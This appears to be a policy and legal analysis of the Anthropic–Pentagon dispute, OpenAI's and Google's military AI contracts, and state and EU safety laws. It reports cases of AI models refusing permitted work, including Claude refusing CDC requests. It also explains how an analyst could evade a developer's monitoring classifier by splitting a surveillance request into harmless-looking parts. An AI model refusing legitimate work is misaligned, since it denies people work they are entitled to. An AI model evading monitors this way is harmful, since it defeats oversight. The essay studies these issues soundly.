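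Her reading seems better, because the majority's has no obvious limit. Every choice a developer makes in training about what a model should and shouldn't do changes its design and operation. National Law Review points out that the majority's reading would also cover ordinary software, since a supplier that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government the product. The majority could answer that the Secretary must still find a significant risk and a need to act, but judges who defer to him on both points will rarely stop him.

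The reasoning also doesn't fit the facts well. In California, neither side disputed that the two restrictions were purely contractual, so the trained refusals the majority relied on may not have covered the two disputed uses. If so, the court upheld the exclusion partly because of a feature that the parties had hardly negotiated over.

Trained refusals are among the main safeguards that internal reviewers examine before they approve a model. Under the D.C. Circuit's ruling, the government can exclude a product from its work because of a safeguard that reviewers required, even if the company installed it openly and in good faith.

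### Whether the government punished speech or a refusal

The majority also upheld the procedure Hegseth had used. The second law normally requires him to obtain a joint recommendation from two senior officials and to notify the company first, but he invoked an exception for urgent national security needs in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. The court found that giving the company a chance to respond afterwards was enough. The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, as Foretek reported in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (2026), and the company filed a second petition challenging the reaffirmation.

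The courts reached opposite conclusions on free speech, partly because they interpreted the Pentagon's continued negotiations differently. The department had kept negotiating after Amodei publicly criticised its position, which suggested to the D.C. majority that his speech had not provoked the exclusion. The majority reasoned that the department had tolerated years of advocacy from Anthropic and acted only when the company refused the clause. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and would then have quietly made a deal.

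Lin gave weight to the timing of the penalties, which came a day after Amodei's public refusal. The timing is limited evidence, because Hegseth had already set his deadline for the day the penalties came. Michael's memorandum supports her view more strongly, because he listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons that the risk had grown, and that has little to do with whether software works.

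Yet the majority's account may be worse for other developers than Lin's. If Lin is right, a company that refused politely and said nothing in public might have lost only the contract, but the majority's account implies that silence would not have helped because the refusal alone was enough. The government's lawyers argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had made no public statements.

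### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, before either the same three judges or the full court. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that he skipped the notice and opportunity to respond that Congress required.

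Foretek reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) that the government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal question of broad significance. That is hard to accept, given how many products the majority's definition could cover. Two days later, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases is a small number to predict from, and courts tend to be especially cautious about military decisions in wartime.

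The full court had apparently not decided by late November 2026. Until it does, Claude remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon, but Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic is not in force.

### Should elected officials decide?

The government's main argument of principle is democratic. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the department (quoted in Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). The America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. It argues that decisions about war must rest with officials accountable to the president and the public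 (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*).

The argument is strong where the military has no other supplier. Only a few companies make frontier models. If all of them prohibited the same use, their executives would in effect be setting military policy, and voters could do little about it directly, even if most of them disagreed.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, but by his own account, Anthropic alone did not have that power. One supplier among several can keep its own product out of a weapon, but it can't stop the military from building the weapon with another supplier's product. Anthropic could only decline to take part, and it had offered to help the military move to a competitor.

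The public holds the government to account through Congress and the courts as well as through the president's appointees. An "all lawful uses" clause leaves every limit to existing law, and in practice the government's own lawyers often decide first what the law allows, sometimes in secret. If Amodei is right that Congress wrote the surveillance laws before anyone could analyse so much data so cheaply, a use may be lawful only because no legislator considered it. The democratic argument is a good reason for Congress to decide which uses to allow and for companies to accept its decision, but a weaker reason to leave that decision to the department that wants the capability.

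### Could a supplier's refusal fail soldiers?

The government also made a practical argument. Its lawyer Eric Hamilton told Lin that Anthropic might go beyond raising concerns and manipulate the software so that it no longer worked as the military expected, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. No evidence supports the fear that Anthropic would interfere remotely, though it is more plausible that Claude itself would refuse a legitimate request at a bad moment.

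A similar problem had already arisen outside the military in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Nobody was acting in bad faith, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its suppliers to fix the problem. An army unit under fire could not wait for such a fix. A model might also refuse permitted work, such as planning a strike that a human will approve, because it resembles something the model has learned to refuse.

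The Pentagon can reduce this risk without any promise from Anthropic. It tests each new version of Claude before approving it for operations, and approved versions don't change. Tests can't cover every request soldiers might make, but that is true of any supplier's complex AI models. The government conceded in California that Claude is technically no riskier than other models whose inner workings users can't inspect.

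Anthropic weakened its case by the way it proposed to handle exceptions. According to Michael, its leaders said on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. They may have meant to offer flexibility, but a commander could find this worse than a flat prohibition. Staff can plan around a fixed rule months in advance, whereas an exception that depends on a phone call involves a company executive during an operation. Michael's memorandum described this as Anthropic demanding "an approval role in the operational decision chain", which is an exaggeration but has some basis.

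The Pentagon's conduct suggests that it didn't fear sabotage very much. It used Anthropic's models to support operations in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This isn't conclusive, because an army may have to keep relying on a supplier it distrusts until it finds a replacement. But Michael was still trying to sign a contract on 4 March, two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat, which is harder to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. In April senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

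### May a seller decline?

Anthropic's simplest argument is that a company may refuse terms it dislikes, and neither court denied this. The Pentagon was also free to refuse Anthropic's terms, and if it had let the agreement lapse and bought from a competitor, Anthropic would have had little to complain about. The Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels, as the law blog Notice & Comment observed, but it invoked a rarely used security law instead.

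The Pentagon has one good reason to want more than an end to its own contract: military contractors also use Claude and are bound by Anthropic's terms. Michael told CNBC in November that Anthropic forbids using its software for "battlefield management applications" and weapons development, and asked who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". If a missile maker relied on Claude, Anthropic's restrictions could apply to a weapon programme even though the Pentagon had never agreed to them.

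Michael's list is longer than the two restrictions at issue in court, perhaps because contractors who buy the ordinary commercial version accept a stricter policy. The Pentagon could still have barred Claude only from particular kinds of work. The D.C. Circuit accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because reviewing each system separately would have been slow, costly and uncertain. A clean break is a reasonable administrative choice, but it makes the exclusion much broader than the problem Michael described.

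Anthropic's second argument, that the technology is unreliable, supports its restriction on autonomous weapons better than its other restriction. Developers know how their models fail, and a model that makes up facts or misreads instructions should not be choosing whom to kill. The military knows more about its weapons and the conditions in which soldiers use them, so neither side alone could judge how a model would perform in a weapon. Anthropic based its judgment on its own training and tests, but an independent evaluation would have been more persuasive to a customer that suspected the company of political motives.

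Amodei's concern about AI surveillance was mostly that it would work. A reliable system for tracking millions of Americans would threaten their liberty more than an unreliable one, so better test results wouldn't answer his objection. Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". A company is entitled to set limits based on its values, but those limits aren't technical findings, and staff who assess models for dangerous abilities have no special authority over them. If later versions of Claude became reliable enough for autonomous weapons, Anthropic would have to lift that restriction or admit that reliability had never been the only reason for it.

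### What the refusal achieved

Anthropic never accepted the clause on all lawful uses, despite a direct threat from the Secretary of War and an order from the president. Anthropic and the Pentagon came close to a deal on 4 March, and without the final drafts it is impossible to say how much either had conceded. But Anthropic's two restrictions appear to have survived, unlike its earlier promise to pause development.

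Whether the military avoided the forbidden uses is much less certain. The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. When asked in November whether the department still used Claude at all, Michael said it did not use it for war or supply chain activities, or for "those things that they refuse to do". There is no public evidence that the military ever used Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or autonomous killing. But Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude, so it probably would not have known about such uses.

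Even if the Pentagon has kept Claude out of autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it can try other companies' models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. If the military wanted either kind of system, Anthropic's refusal may have delayed it and denied it a model it admired, but is unlikely to have changed its decision. A limit would change what the government does only if other suppliers also held to it or Congress made it law.

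The financial cost to Anthropic is disputed. The company told the court that the full ban could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. These figures come from Anthropic, which had reason to stress the damage, and the revenue estimates are forecasts made before Lin struck down the wider ban.

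The exclusion did not deter investors for long. The D.C. Circuit noted that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since then. The company's November listing raised a record $81.3 billion, according to Adevărul. Government work was a small part of a fast-growing business. Anthropic's valuation might have risen further without the dispute, but the company could clearly afford to refuse the Pentagon.

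A smaller developer, or one that depended on defence contracts, might not survive the same treatment. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar penalties without warning, and 38 employees of major AI companies said the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the technology's risks. Safety staff at those companies can still recommend limits on military use, but their executives now have a rough idea of the penalties they may face if they agree.

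## Can a contract or a developer-run filter restrict a military customer after delivery?

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Trump and Hegseth moved to exclude Anthropic. It accepted the "all lawful uses" terms that Anthropic had refused, but planned to deliver its models only through a cloud service, with filters that it would run itself. OpenAI therefore expected to be able to check compliance with its limits, instead of having to trust the Pentagon as Anthropic did.

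If OpenAI is right that it can enforce the conditions its safety reviewers set, their approval can still constrain a military customer after delivery. Otherwise, the customer can choose whether to follow those conditions.

### The clauses OpenAI published

The full contract is not public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces the main clauses and names three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions, such as those in a social credit system. On 2 March, after public criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added stricter wording on surveillance. The only remedy OpenAI mentions for a breach is ending the contract.

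| Term | Who interprets it first | Who could see a breach | Could later law or policy change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use for "all lawful purposes" | The Pentagon's lawyers | Mainly the Pentagon | Yes, except where the contract fixes today's rules |
| No independent direction of autonomous weapons where the rules require human control | The Pentagon, which writes many of those rules | The military unit using the weapon | OpenAI says no; the published wording is unclear |
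| No high-stakes decisions that the same rules reserve for a human | The Pentagon | OpenAI might see the model's advice, but not what an officer did with it | As for weapons |
| No intentional domestic surveillance | The Pentagon, which knows the purpose of each search | OpenAI, if its filters recognise the request | OpenAI says no; the clause refers to "applicable laws" |
| Cloud-only delivery | Both sides; the meaning is fairly plain | OpenAI | Not without a new agreement |
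| Filters that OpenAI runs and updates | OpenAI | OpenAI; users notice blocked requests | Not directly |
| Cleared OpenAI staff "in the loop" | Unclear, since no published clause gives them power to stop a use | The staff, as far as their access goes | The government can withdraw their clearances |

The weapons clause is much narrower than the red line. It applies only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so it does not restrict a weapon if no rule requires human control of it. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which may not mean that a person approves each attack. Anthropic's ban would have applied regardless of what the policy required.

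The first version of the surveillance clause ruled out only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) cites an objection from Sarah Shoker, former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, that such qualified wording leaves leaders their options and spares them from lying to employees if the Pentagon uses the model in a lawful way they didn't know about.

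The March wording is a real improvement because it prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, even with personal data that the government has bought commercially. Existing law allows many such purchases, so OpenAI obtained the kind of limit beyond existing law that Anthropic had wanted. But the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" exclude information about Americans that analysts collect while watching somebody else. OpenAI also reports that the Pentagon promised to keep its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, off the service unless they sign a new agreement, but that promise does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published.

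OpenAI maintains that a change of law or policy could not loosen these limits, because the contract refers to the rules "as they exist today". The published text only partly supports this. A sentence about testing weapons cites Directive 3000.09 with its date, 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control mentions department policy without a date. The surveillance clause cites laws by year, such as the National Security Act of 1947, but lawyers cite laws that way even after Congress has amended them. An unpublished clause may settle the matter. If none does, OpenAI and the Pentagon could discover during a dispute that they interpret the contract differently.

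Ending the contract is a poor remedy for most breaches because it comes after the harm, loses OpenAI the customer, and could leave soldiers without a tool they rely on. OpenAI's executives had also just seen the government punish a competitor over a contract term. They would probably tolerate one questionable search, and perhaps several, before ending the contract. OpenAI therefore has to rely mainly on its filters.

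It is unclear whether OpenAI's safety reviewers examined any of this before the announcement. Altman later admitted that the deal's launch had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's robotics and hardware work, resigned on 7 March, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation were lines that "deserved more deliberation than they got". She was not a safety reviewer, but the speed of the deal fits her account.

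### One forbidden request in two places

A developer that runs a model on its own servers receives every request and can keep records, block answers, change its filters overnight, or close accounts. If a customer runs a copy on a network with no outside connection, the developer can do none of this without the customer's help.

Suppose a military analyst has phone location data bought from a broker and asks a model to list everyone who attended protests in twelve American cities, with their home addresses. OpenAI's amended contract and Anthropic's usage policy both appear to forbid this.

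On a service that OpenAI runs, the request passes through a classifier, a smaller model that monitors the main one. If the classifier recognises the request, it can stop the answer and alert OpenAI. An employee with security clearance can then read the exchange and ask the Pentagon to explain it. If the analyst rewords the request and tries again, OpenAI can adjust the classifier, and as a last resort it can withdraw the service.

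But a classifier processes text and data, and often can't detect what they will be used for. The analyst could remove the city names and ask only which device numbers appear in several lists, then look up the owners with different software. The work may also be split this way without any intent to evade the classifier. In a large agency, one office may match the numbers and another find the addresses, and neither request would look like surveillance of Americans. The analyst's superiors may also reply that they are searching for a foreign agent, which would be hard for OpenAI's employee to check.

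On an isolated network, the same request reaches a copy of the model that the developer can't observe. The model may refuse because of its training, but the analyst can then rephrase the request or try another company's model. Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's prompts or risk scores, so if the model answers, the company would learn of the breach only if somebody in the government or at a contractor reported it.

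Anthropic regains some influence when the customer wants a better model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody can update a delivered Claude model like ordinary software, and that Anthropic has to train a new one to replace it. Frontier models go out of date quickly, so the Pentagon would need the company's cooperation again fairly soon. That dependence might deter a customer from flagrant breaches, but only if the developer learns of them.

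OpenAI's arrangement is somewhere between the two. A cloud service for classified work has to meet the government's security rules, and OpenAI has not published whose machines the service runs on or which records its staff can read. OpenAI claims that the design lets it "independently verify" that the Pentagon is respecting the red lines. Its staff could do that only if they could see the prompts, or at least the classifier's reports, without asking the Pentagon's permission each time.

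The Pentagon's rules for a different kind of AI service put the customer in charge of monitoring. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction, effective September 2026, that requires suppliers of approved coding tools to guarantee that they will not share government prompts and to let designated authorities audit and monitor how people use the tools. The instruction covers only software development, and a supplier could presumably still read prompts on the department's behalf. But the military will be at least as careful with its intelligence questions as it is with its code.

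### How much the cloud rules out

OpenAI argues that cloud-only delivery makes fully autonomous weapons impossible because such a weapon would need a model on board. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has lost its radio link and must choose a target by itself, but less convincing for the steps before the attack. Glover reports that an unnamed source told The Verge that large models in the cloud already do much of the identifying and tracking of targets. OpenAI's model could therefore find the target and recommend the strike while a simpler program on the drone carried it out.

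Limiting a model to the cloud does not by itself prevent mass surveillance. The same source pointed out that mass surveillance involves so much data that practically nobody could do it outside the cloud, so the filters are the only obstacle.

Katrina Mulligan, who heads OpenAI's national security partnerships, defends that reliance on filters. She wrote that technical controls are often more reliable than contract clauses, and that critics were wrong to treat one usage provision as the only safeguard. She is right about requests that a filter can recognise, because it can block them when an analyst makes them, which a clause can't do. But the hardest cases depend on whose data it is and what the agency wants it for, and filters mostly can't address those questions, though a contract clause can.

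Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to employees on 27 February, according to a news report cited by the court. He had just lost the customer to OpenAI, so his opinion alone is weak support for the claim. OpenAI could provide evidence by publishing how many forbidden requests its filters catch in an unclassified test, including requests that testers have split into harmless-looking parts.

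### What Google and the other suppliers accepted

Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 whose reported terms give it less control than OpenAI claims to have. The technology news site The Information first reported the terms, citing a person familiar with the matter. According to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which relayed that report, the two sides agree that they do not intend the system for mass surveillance inside the United States or for autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either "without appropriate human oversight and control". The agreement gives Google no right to control or veto lawful operational decisions, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.

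Several outlets have repeated these terms, but they seem to come from a single source. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) does cite its own source for the permission to use Google's Gemini models for "all lawful use", but it credits The Information for the duty to adjust filters. The full terms are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, so outsiders can't check the wording.

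If the quotation is accurate, the restriction is weak. "Should not" expresses an expectation more than a duty, and the words about human oversight may apply to the surveillance limit as well as the weapons limit, in which case mass surveillance would be acceptable if a person supervised it properly. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote that his company "can't veto usage" and had settled for "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

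Google's duty to adjust its filters matters more for safety approvals than its lack of a veto. Google's reviewers may have approved the model with its usual filters in place. If so, and the Pentagon has those filters loosened, soldiers will use a different system from the one the reviewers approved. A company could require a new review before each adjustment, but Google has apparently not said that it does.

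OpenAI, by contrast, claims "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, but it also lets the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. The two promises conflict whenever a filter blocks a lawful request, and no published clause determines which prevails.

Internal review had more effect at Google before the company made a commitment. Tom's Hardware reported that in February, after an internal ethics review, Google left a $100 million Pentagon prize challenge to build voice-controlled drone swarms. The review may have led Google to withdraw, but two months later the company accepted the much broader agreement.

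Elon Musk's xAI also supplies models for classified use, according to The Jerusalem Post. The terms of its agreement do not appear to be public, and neither do the terms of Microsoft's and Amazon's. Microsoft and Amazon could in principle act as monitors, since they can run other developers' models as well as their own. Third-party cloud providers already help the Pentagon test new Claude models before the military uses them, but there is no sign that they check afterwards whether the military respects a developer's limits.

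OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the same terms. Google's reported terms suggest that the Pentagon did not insist on OpenAI's terms, or that Google did not want them. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, has said that avoiding dependence on a single supplier is a priority. That is prudent for any buyer, but it also means each supplier's filters restrict the Pentagon less. If OpenAI blocks the search for protesters, the analyst's superiors can ask Google to adjust its filters and run the search there instead.

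### Could a filter get its owner excluded?

In March, Mulligan said that, as she understood the Pentagon's position, developers could build their models however they liked, including to refuse any request, as long as they did not try to govern operations through usage policies. Six months later, the government persuaded the D.C. Circuit that the refusals Anthropic had trained into its models helped to justify excluding the company.

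Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. That worry applies more to OpenAI's filters than it did to Claude Gov, because Anthropic cannot alter a model after delivering it, whereas OpenAI advertises that it can update its filters at any time.

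The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reported that Anthropic's request quotes the majority as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". That definition could cover OpenAI's plan, which consists entirely of operating and controlling the filters. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that any developer able to push updates to its software is now a potential supply chain risk.

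Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI can argue that the Pentagon agreed to its filters. A Secretary who excluded OpenAI for running a filter that his department had accepted in writing would look unreasonable. But Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas describing the danger as a supplier blocking functions that the Pentagon "deems contractually authorized and necessary". Under that wording, the Pentagon judges what the contract authorises. Since the contract authorises all lawful purposes, the Pentagon could decide that it had authorised whatever the filter blocked.

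The ruling permits an exclusion but does not require one, and the full court may still reconsider it. Until then, before OpenAI tightens a filter on the military service, its lawyers have good reason to ask whether the Pentagon will object.

The military has a legitimate worry about filters, too. The America First Policy Institute argues that a supplier of vital AI creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Even a very accurate filter makes mistakes. If soldiers and analysts sent a hypothetical 200,000 proper requests a day, a filter that wrongly blocked one in a thousand would stop 200 of them daily, some of which might be urgent.

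A filter that records suspicious requests without blocking them would avoid most of that harm. Claude Gov's monitor already works this way, except that the developer can't read the results. If employees with security clearances could read them within a day, the developer could detect breaches without interrupting operations. Their review would come too late to prevent the first search for protesters, but it could well prevent later ones. OpenAI has not said which requests its filters block and which they only record.

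### Who approves an autonomous weapon?

The military has its own safety approval for autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires realistic testing and a design that lets commanders exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force.

The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve most such weapons before formal development begins. The weapon needs a second approval before troops receive it, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. A substantial change to the weapon's algorithms or intended targets restarts the process.

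As written, this procedure is stricter than OpenAI's, in which the chief executive alone decides. But all the approvers work for the department that wants the weapon. One of them, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated with Anthropic.

The senior review also does not cover semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected, or operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming missiles. The whole directive excludes cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, and systems that are not weapons. A language model that ranks targets for an officer to approve would probably not need the senior review, even if the officer approved nearly everything it suggested.

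The deputy secretary of defense can waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense (2023). In 2019, seven years after the directive first appeared, a spokesperson told the same publication that no weapon had yet had to go through the review. Either no programme had combined the features that trigger a review, or the department had waived it each time. When Human Rights Watch (2023) sought a newer answer, an official said he could not comment on individual weapons, so outsiders can't tell whether the review has ever stopped anything.

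At a hearing in July 2026, the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the Pentagon had to be able to trust its supplier because AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them, Fortune (2026) reported. But the directive calls for weapons technology that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. If the lawyers were right, a frontier model from any supplier should have great trouble passing the Pentagon's own review.

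### Whether the directive can bind its authors

The limit in OpenAI's weapons clause comes partly from Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change without asking OpenAI. One deputy secretary of defense signed the first version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), and another signed its replacement in 2023. The deputy secretary may also waive the review that the directive requires.

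In April 2026, within weeks of the contract, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets but didn't publish it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter that envisages AI starting actions while humans monitor them, and suggests that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter concerns the future and doesn't authorise a weapon, but it suggests that the Pentagon may want to require less human control. If the Pentagon did so, OpenAI's clause would forbid less, unless the contract ties it to the 2023 rules.

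If the contract does fix the 2023 version of the directive, OpenAI could object to the Pentagon using its models under a later, looser version. That would be a real constraint. But the 2023 version already allows autonomous weapons that the senior officials approve, and it lets the deputy secretary waive most of the review in an emergency. Such a waiver would comply with the version fixed in the contract.

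The directive still constrains people lower in the department. A programme manager can't lawfully put an autonomous weapon into service just because a test went well, and has to document any claim that the weapon is exempt. Rewriting a public directive also attracts attention and requires several offices to agree. But the department's leaders can rewrite it, so for them it is closer to a recommendation.

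An agency can loosen its own rules after signing a contract that relies on them. In 2026 the Department of Homeland Security revised its AI directive to let its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. The officer must consult others, record the reasons, and stay within the law and government-wide policy. A supplier whose contract prohibited only what the directive prohibits would have lost much of its protection, even though the contract had not changed.

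Congress could write the Pentagon's rules into law, so that the Pentagon could not change them on its own. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would do this for the directive's review, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft requires that operators be able to supervise a weapon and shut it down, which would partly define the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also creates a register of failures and near misses. Most of the testing would fall to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

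## Does the law make an internal safety approval binding?

Since 1 January 2026, a large AI developer that ignores its own safety framework may be breaking Californian law. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that start in 2027, and the European Union has a code of practice backed by much larger fines. These rules mostly enforce whatever the company wrote, so they make a safety approval binding only if the company's framework does. Some rules also require outsiders to check a developer's work, and a few let a government stop a model that the developer has approved. In June 2026, the US government used an export law to stop two of Anthropic's models.

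### Holding a developer to its own framework

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. The law requires developers of the most capable models to write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

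SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. The law requires a review but lets the company choose who makes the decision. OpenAI's rules allow the chief executive to reject the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, so a launch over the group's objection would normally comply with the law. If a company promised never to launch without its reviewers' consent, launching over their objection would be illegal. Executives who want to be able to overrule reviewers therefore have a reason not to make that promise.

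Companies can also keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the document they write to comply with the law. The blogger Mowshowitz points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A company may reasonably keep its more ambitious goals out of a document that prosecutors can enforce. But if the legal document is less demanding, executives can violate the voluntary policy without breaking the law, as long as they don't mislead the public about it.

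California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its November listing, so the fine alone would hardly deter it. A lawsuit might deter it, because the state could demand the company's records and learn what the reviewers had recommended.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendments brought it close to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which adds a yearly audit.

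The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, is voluntary. It sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, which is compulsory, and companies that don't sign must show their compliance another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
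| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits a year later | Duties from August 2025; fines due from August 2026 |
| Main duty | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Publish and follow a framework | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
| Required outside check | None | None | Yearly independent audit | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
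| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Separate maximum for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Use inside the company | Covered | Apparently covered, as in California | Covered | Partly covered |
| Military use | Lawful federal activity excluded | Probably the same | Probably the same | Purely military systems excluded |
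| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The figure for New York comes from Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a developer with $20 billion in annual turnover, the EU's maximum would be $600 million.

The American laws cover internal use more fully than OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* does. Californian developers must regularly give the state's emergency services office a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Illinois will require similar summaries, and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). These reports matter because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model. However, a company's own summary may leave out an objection that executives rejected.

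All these laws are weak when the customer is the military. California's definition of catastrophic risk, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), excludes the lawful activity of the federal government. If the Pentagon lawfully used a model in an attack that killed hundreds of people, the developer would apparently not have had to assess that risk beforehand. Like an "all lawful uses" clause, the exclusion leaves the limits to other laws. New York and Illinois borrowed heavily from California, so the same exclusion probably applies there. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* (Public.Law) also lets companies redact what they publish to protect national security, but they must describe and justify the redaction as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

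It is unclear whether California has enforced SB 53 against anyone. The disputed release of GPT-5.3-Codex would have been a natural first case, because it came five weeks after the law took effect and the dispute was about what OpenAI's framework required. But the framework was ambiguous, so California could easily have failed to prove a violation. New York and Illinois have had nothing to enforce.

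### Outside checks

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require a developer to hire an independent auditor to check each year whether it has complied with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The bill also has rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification, since the other American laws rely largely on companies' own reports.

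An auditor with good access could find out that executives launched a model over reviewers' objections. Whether this was a violation would still depend on the framework. Because the audit happens once a year, it may come many months after customers began using the model. It is better suited to finding a pattern, such as reviewers repeatedly getting too little time, than to stopping a particular release. The audit duty does not begin until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

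The EU's code comes closer to a check before release. Signatories are supposed to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few evaluators, but a company in a hurry may claim it after only a brief search.

Mandatory government testing before every release might not constrain executives either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal for such tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that assesses frontier models. The center could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline, the developer could go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can also go ahead when its advisory group hasn't finished a review. The institute concludes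 that such a rule has force only if the center has enough staff and equipment to keep up with every release. Congress would set the center's budget, so a later Congress could weaken the check by cutting funds, without changing the law.

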